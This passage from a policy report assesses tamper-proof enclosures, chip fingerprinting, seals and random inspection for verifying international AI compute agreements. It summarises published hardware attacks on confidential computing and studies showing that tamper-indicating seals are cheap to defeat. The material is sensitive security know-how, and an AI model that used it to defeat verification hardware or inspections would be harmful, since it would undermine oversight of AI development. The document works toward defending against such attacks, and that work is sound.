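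The audits contain little about whether the protection works, and GAO did not evaluate whether any programme's protection was sufficient. *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a GAO follow-up, reports that four of the five programmes with relevant experience had trouble deciding how much protection was enough. They had no model for comparing the strength of different options, and intelligence reports sometimes conflicted on what foreign countries could reverse-engineer.

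### What secrecy hides

The department normally classifies the techniques used on a particular weapon because disclosing them could help an attacker. Its database of techniques was also classified, and even the format of the anti-tamper plan is available only through a restricted website. Outsiders can therefore learn the procedure and some of the costs, but not which designs failed in testing or how long the others lasted.

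GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) reports that even staff who handle foreign requests for sensitive technology sometimes don't learn why a request was refused, because they lack the necessary clearance.

This may be tolerable for a weapon, since only the US government has to judge whether the protection is adequate. For an enclosure used under a treaty, two rivals have to agree that it is. If the United States supplied a classified design, China would have to accept that it contained no hidden weakness or remote control. If the United States disclosed the design and test results, it might also reveal how to attack its own weapons. A design for joint use would probably have to be developed separately, from techniques that both sides were willing to publish.

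A university group that breaks an enclosure will usually publish the result, but an intelligence agency has strong reasons to keep it secret. The absence of a published break of the current level 4 devices is therefore decent evidence that academic attackers have not broken them, but much weaker evidence that states have not.

### Attacks on chips without an enclosure

Recent attacks on confidential computing show that an attacker needs little equipment when no enclosure protects the hardware. In 2025, three research projects attacked the connection between a server's processor and its memory. All three attacks required physical access to the server.

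Battering RAM, led by researchers at KU Leuven, used about $50 of equipment to get past the memory protections of Intel and AMD server processors. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an Intel attestation key for under $1,000. TEE.fail achieved similar results on newer Intel and AMD systems, also for under $1,000. The researchers could use the stolen keys to forge attestations, including ones that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on.

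Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks lie outside the threat model for these products. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but it doesn't help a treaty partner who suspects the building's owner. The attacks strongly support putting the processor, its memory and the wiring between them inside an enclosure. They don't show how well an enclosure would work, because none of the attacked servers had a tamper-responsive one.

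### The cost of altering many chips

For chip governance, the cost per altered chip often matters more than whether an attack is possible. In an informal online discussion, someone at a company that makes enclosures estimated that altering one chip would cost under $1,000, but others questioned whether this would hold for a modern accelerator. Equipment is probably not the main obstacle. Anderson notes that laboratories rent out advanced chip-editing machines for about $100 an hour, and that skilled reverse engineers are now the scarce resource.

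A simple model shows why the failure rate is so important. Suppose a chip costs $P$, each attempt costs $m$, and a share $y$ of attempts leaves the attacker with a working altered chip. The other attempts destroy the chip. The attacker would have had to pay $P$ for a working chip anyway, so the extra cost of each altered one is

$$\frac{P+m}{y}-P=\frac{m}{y}+P\,\frac{1-y}{y}$$

The first term on the right is the cost of the work, including failed attempts, and the second is the cost of the destroyed chips. The table uses illustrative values of $P$ = $30,000 and $m$ = $1,000.

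| Share of attempts that succeed | Work | Destroyed chips | Extra cost per altered chip | Extra cost for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| 90% | $1,100 | $3,300 | $4,400 | $44 million |
| 50% | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 | $320 million |

If every attempt succeeded, a designer would have to make the work 32 times as expensive to impose the same cost as a 50% failure rate. Destroying chips can therefore deter a bulk attack more than adding labour does. The attacker in the last row also has to obtain 20,000 chips to get 10,000 working ones, which may be harder than raising the money if export controls limit the supply.

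All this assumes that a failed attempt ruins the chip. If the enclosure only erases keys, an attacker who wants unrestricted computing power may lose nothing by failing.

The model also leaves out the cost of developing the attack. If that were $100 million, it would add $10,000 per chip for an attacker who altered 10,000 chips, but only $100 for one who altered a million. The success rate would probably rise with practice. $320 million might not deter a large state that considered the resulting AI system vital to its security.

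The deterrent is much weaker when the attacker wants a secret. Even at a 1% success rate, the expected cost of one success would be $3.1 million, which is very little for the weights of a leading model. An outside thief would struggle to obtain 100 machines containing those weights, but an attacker who owns the machines and wants a signing key would not have this problem.

Designers can at least limit the damage from one stolen key. Anderson notes that pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so a pirate who broke one card could make any number of counterfeits, whereas a thief who broke a bank card could rob only that account. Each accelerator should have its own key, so that other parties can revoke a stolen one without affecting the rest.

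### A test that would measure the cost

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but their view doesn't establish what this would cost per device. A red-team test, in which hired experts try to break in, could provide some numbers, but only if it measured more than whether the team eventually succeeded.

The team should start with the full design and plenty of practice units, as a state that had helped to build the enclosure would. The organisers would record the time and money the team spent before its first success, which is the development cost. The team would then use its method to attack a fixed batch of new, working units, so that the organisers could measure the two unknowns in the model, the cost of each attempt and the share of attempts that succeed. Finally, inspectors would examine the altered units alongside untouched ones, without knowing which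 were which.

A batch of 30 units could give a useful result. If the team failed on all of them, the organisers could be about 95% confident that its success rate was below 10%. At the illustrative prices above, a rate that low would add at least $280,000 to the cost of each altered chip. The 30 accelerators would cost $900,000, a small sum compared with the price of a large data centre. But the result would apply only to that team and the methods it tried, and a better-funded team might succeed much more often.

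Choosing a team to test the enclosure is harder under a treaty. Each side will trust its own experts most, but a government whose experts find a way in may prefer to report failure and save the method for later. Independent teams offered a large reward for success would have less reason to hide a successful attack, so their failures would be more convincing evidence that the enclosure is secure.

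## Inspecting sealed chips under an international agreement

Once an enclosure has passed testing, someone still has to fit it to the right chips and check it for as long as the agreement lasts. The closest precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. An AI agreement could follow much of the same routine by registering each chip, sealing it while both sides watch, monitoring it, and inspecting a random sample.

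### What a sealed chip proves

An intact enclosure gives inspectors good reason to trust the signed reports from the chip inside. But even if the seals on every registered chip are intact, the owner could have other chips that are not registered. In the third part of the flexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be very difficult to prove that a government has no secret data centre. Smugglers are estimated to have taken 450,000 chips into China, so the number of unregistered chips could be large. The makers' records would show who first bought the smuggled chips, but not where they are now.

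Evidence about unregistered chips has to come from sources other than chip inspections. Aarne and Petrie also propose registering data centres, chip factories and chipmaking equipment, and inspecting them at random. They expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained new buildings and for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes. Electricity use and heat can also reveal a large site. However, Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other supercomputing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method.

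### Registering the chips

For chips already in use, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on makers' records and any government registries. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of companies own most of the chips.

New chips are easier to register because inspectors can follow them from the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning guarantee processors to testing facilities at random, shipping devices in tamper-evident packaging, and taking about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With only 100 altered devices, the chance would be about 10%.

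The register also has to identify the chip itself, and labels do this poorly. In a 2026 prosecution over servers smuggled to China, US authorities alleged that labels had been moved to get past checks. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) showed that radio tags and other electronic inventory tags were easy to counterfeit or move from one object to another. They warn against relying on inventory systems for security, because these systems are designed for counting rather than for detecting cheating.

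A more promising check uses small manufacturing differences in the chip as a fingerprint. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a test in which a GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. The inspector supplies a number that changes the race, then compares the result with one recorded for the same number before the chip was sold. The inspector uses a new number each time, so the owner can't reuse an old result.

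Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200s in 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs 100% of the time. These are good results, but the sample was small. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 98.5%, and an error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 mismatches among 100,000 chips. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use, or that an owner couldn't imitate a chip in software.

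Two other studies fingerprinted GPUs using delays in reaching memory from different parts of the chip. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in telling apart two GPUs of the same model whose average delays were almost identical. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, also report 100% accuracy, but on the easier task of telling apart two different GPU models. More usefully, they found that one GPU's fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load.

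A matching fingerprint is evidence that no one has replaced the chip. It doesn't show whether someone has opened the enclosure or altered the wiring around the chip, so inspectors would still need to examine the seal.

### Sealing under joint observation

Inspectors could watch a factory fit the enclosures to new chips. In an existing data centre, the owner may not let foreign inspectors touch its machines. Johnston and colleagues describe the same difficulty in nuclear treaties, where inspectors sometimes may only watch while the facility's staff attach or remove a seal. Few seals are designed to resist an installer who may want to cheat. Inspectors could choose at random which seals from a batch to use and which to take away and examine, so that whoever prepared the batch can't know which ones will be examined.

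The IAEA has used a copper and brass seal since the 1960s. The seal closes a wire loop around a container or hatch, and has unique markings on its inside surfaces. To check it, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. It is gradually replacing the metal seal with one made of aluminium and polycarbonate, which inspectors can check on site with a handheld reader.

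Other seals use optical fibre. A passive version relies on photographs of the end of a fibre bundle, which look different if someone has cut or replaced the bundle. An electronic version sends regular pulses of light around a loop and records any interruption. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a new electronic seal has begun to replace the older optical system and is in use at eight facilities in four states.

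The best-known evidence on how well seals work comes from a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The team tried to open seals and then restore or replace them without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team succeeded with all 244 designs it studied closely, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards.

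| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each later attack on the same design | $0.62 | $0.05 |

Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it, but none of the seals needed a sophisticated attack. More expensive seals were barely harder to defeat, with each extra dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed. Electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious physical damage. An earlier study, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), reached similar conclusions after 289 attacks.

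These figures can't be applied directly to chip enclosures. Most of the seals were small devices that close a door or container, whereas a security mesh covers a whole surface. The tests are also about 20 years old and don't cover the IAEA's newest seals. But the results are a strong reason not to accept an enclosure just because it is expensive or because nuclear inspectors use something similar.

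Detecting tampering also depends heavily on the inspector. Johnston found that about 60% of the seal attacks he studied had simple, cheap countermeasures, often a change in how people installed or checked the seal. Most inspectors, for example, didn't have a genuine seal for comparison. In a separate test, 72 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at identifying which food and medicine packages a student had opened and reclosed.

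Johnston proposes improving seals by storing a secret in each one when it is installed and having the seal erase the secret if anyone opens it. The inspector then checks for the secret, which a counterfeiter doesn't know, instead of looking for damage. The chance of guessing a four-byte secret is one in 4.3 billion. Johnston's team built one such seal from less than $8 of parts. A tamper-responsive enclosure that erases its signing key works the same way, and inspectors could check it remotely by requesting a signature. This is a good reason to have enclosures erase their keys even where the agreement requires only tamper evidence. But the check fails if an attacker can copy the key before the enclosure erases it.

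### Monitoring between visits

The IAEA combines seals with cameras, radiation detectors and records of what each facility holds. Its cameras, electronic seals and other digital systems had more than 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025, or fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses. With the same reliability, 100,000 chip enclosures that each reported once a day could have up to 100 failures a day.

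By the end of 2024, the IAEA was using a laser system at five facilities in four states to detect anyone entering a spent fuel storage area, as an alternative to sealing each cask. Monitoring an area would be harder in a data centre, because technicians visit racks regularly, while casks can stay undisturbed for years. A sensor that only detects movement would raise constant alarms. Cameras would have to show which machine a technician opened, and someone would have to compare that with the repair records.

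Computer analysis could reduce the work of inspection. The IAEA has authorised software to review surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities and reports that it saves inspectors substantial time.

For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest tamper-resistant cameras installed by a trusted party, approximate location checks, and logs of when each device has been on or off. The owner would have to explain any period without power, since it is a good opportunity to tamper. The cameras must not reveal what the chips are computing. Secrecy is a bigger problem here than in a spent-fuel store, because a data centre may hold model weights, customers' data and military work.

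Inspections depend on the state continuing to allow access. The IAEA (2026) reported that its inspectors had been unable for nearly a year to verify Iran's previously declared enriched uranium. A state that shut out chip inspectors would give the other parties a clear warning, but they would no longer know what was happening to the chips.

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose a country has registered $N$ chips and altered $d$ of them. Inspectors examine $n$ chips at random and recognise an altered one with probability $q$. Their chance of finding at least one is approximately

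$$1-\left(1-\frac{qn}{N}\right)^d$$

The table shows how many inspections would give a 95% chance of success among 100,000 chips, assuming that 0.1% of intact seals look broken.

| Altered chips | Share recognised | Inspections needed | Altered chips found, on average | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 300 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | Half | 600 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | All | 26,000 | 2.6 | 26 |
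| 10 | Half | 52,000 | 2.6 | 52 |

The first row would be almost the same for a million chips if 1% of them were altered, so inspections don't have to increase with the number of chips. At ten minutes each, 300 inspections would take 50 hours of work.

By contrast, finding one of only ten altered chips would take 26,000 inspections, nearly the number of seals the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. At ten minutes each, the inspections would take more than 4,000 hours. About nine in ten of the seals that looked broken would be false alarms.

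Inspectors could spread the work over twelve monthly visits, checking a new random sample of 2,500 chips each time. This would also give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten chips altered before the first visit. But the owner might have used the altered chips for most of a year before inspectors found one.

The calculation also assumes that the owner can't influence the sample. The inspectors must choose the chips, and the owner must have too little time to replace or repair them before the inspectors arrive. A bigger uncertainty is how often inspectors would recognise an altered chip, because nobody has published a value of $q$ for AI chip enclosures. If they recognise none of the altered chips, examining all 100,000 won't help. The blind comparison of altered and untouched units in a red-team test would provide an estimate of $q$.

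### Repairs and broken seals

Repairs would probably be the busiest part of the system. At the hardware fault rate seen in Llama 3 training, 100,000 accelerators would have about 14,000 faults a year, or nearly 40 a day. Many would not require opening an enclosure, but if one in ten did, inspectors would have to supervise about four openings a day.

An owner could also report a working chip as broken to take it away. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that failed devices be discarded in a verifiable way, for example at a trusted facility that destroys them. Inspectors could check the chip's fingerprint before the chip leaves, if it still works well enough to produce one. The replacement would need its own entry in the register and a new seal. If the broken device might still contain model weights, the owner would also want proof that nobody had copied them before the device was destroyed.

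When a seal looks broken, the parties need a procedure they agreed on in advance. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI explains that cheating becomes safer if a state can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual false alarms look like, then agreeing on steps that require increasing disclosure until the parties can attribute the anomaly to error or malice.

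If a chip's seal looks suspicious, inspectors might first review the camera footage and power log, then check the fingerprint and replace the enclosure, and then send the old enclosure or the whole device to a laboratory that both sides accept. The chip should stay out of service in the meantime. One suspicious seal would be weak evidence of cheating, but three in a sample of 300 would be much stronger, since independent false alarms would produce three or more only about 0.4% of the time. False alarms might not be independent, however, because one bad batch of seals or one overheated room could cause several at once.

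### Flaws planted in the design

Both sides have to trust the enclosure, so both will probably want to help design it. That would give each side a chance to build in a weakness that only it knows about. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They think a subtle flaw would be even harder to find in a physical defence, because designing physical defences is a less established science than cryptography.

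The preferred remedy is a new design that the two sides develop together, justifying every choice. If one side can't explain why it wants a particular material or sensor position, the other can insist on an alternative. Publishing the design openly and rewarding people who find flaws would add outside scrutiny.

States that can't cooperate so closely could duplicate the protection. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the added cost of security might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Nesting the enclosures would also make cooling and repair harder.

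Another option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for its rival's chips. The builder then wants an enclosure that the owner can't get through. This is attractive for tamper-evident enclosures but much riskier for ones that disable the chip, because the builder could include a hidden way to trigger them and shut down its rival's data centres. For a similar reason, Aarne and Petrie reject this approach for guarantee processors.

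Joint design also can't guarantee that the factory makes what the designers approved. Cankaya cites research on malicious changes to the chemical make-up of a chip's transistors. These changes add no circuits and are nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Inspectors who took detailed images of one device in 1,000 might miss such a change in every device they examined.

### How much should depend on the enclosure

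Aarne and Petrie want random inspections to back up the enclosure. Ansari also argues for tamper-evident assurance on the IAEA model, and says the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and make cheating by states detectable. Ansari considers it economically implausible that states would physically attack thousands of chips, and worries more about flaws inserted during manufacture.

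That is too confident about physical attacks. A large state could afford to alter 10,000 chips, which would cost between $10 million and $320 million at the illustrative prices used earlier, plus the cost of developing the attack. The comparison with the IAEA also needs care, given Johnston's results. Nuclear safeguards combine seals with cameras, records and access, and a chip agreement that copied only the seals would be much weaker.

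Onni Aarne, a flexHEG co-author, has also proposed extending the protection to the whole building. Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025) suggests combining attestation from the processors and network equipment with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. Outsiders could then check what the machines were running and whether anyone had interfered with them. Many of the parts exist, but Aarne says they need common standards before a government could require them or a treaty could refer to them.

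Cankaya proposes a design that does not rely on chips both sides trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and by Cankaya's account have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The design uses network taps like those described earlier, with the checking facility on site. Each side uses its own processors there to repeat a random sample of the computations and check that they produce the recorded output. Neither side's processors can release a result unless the other side's agree.

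Cankaya's proposal resembles the flexHEG proposals in that Aarne and Petrie's duplicated guarantee processors also check each other. The main difference is that Aarne and Petrie need an enclosure that both sides trust to protect the comparison, whereas Cankaya relies on guarded premises and simple optical parts that both sides can inspect. Cankaya treats seals as only one layer of defence and wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters, and what they touch.

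For existing data centres, Cankaya's approach looks more practical because it needs no new accelerators and would give inspectors far fewer devices to protect than sealing every chip would. But the taps only collect evidence. If a state expelled the inspectors, its accelerators would keep working, whereas a tamper-responsive enclosure might disable them when the state tried to open it.

The choice of enclosure also depends on the number of buildings. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare enclosures of different sizes and conclude that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they tried seriously. One of their schemes combines special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate, jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. They deliberately assume that developers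 will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Guards and cameras would then have to cover every site, and sealing individual chips or trays would become more attractive because the protection moves with the hardware.
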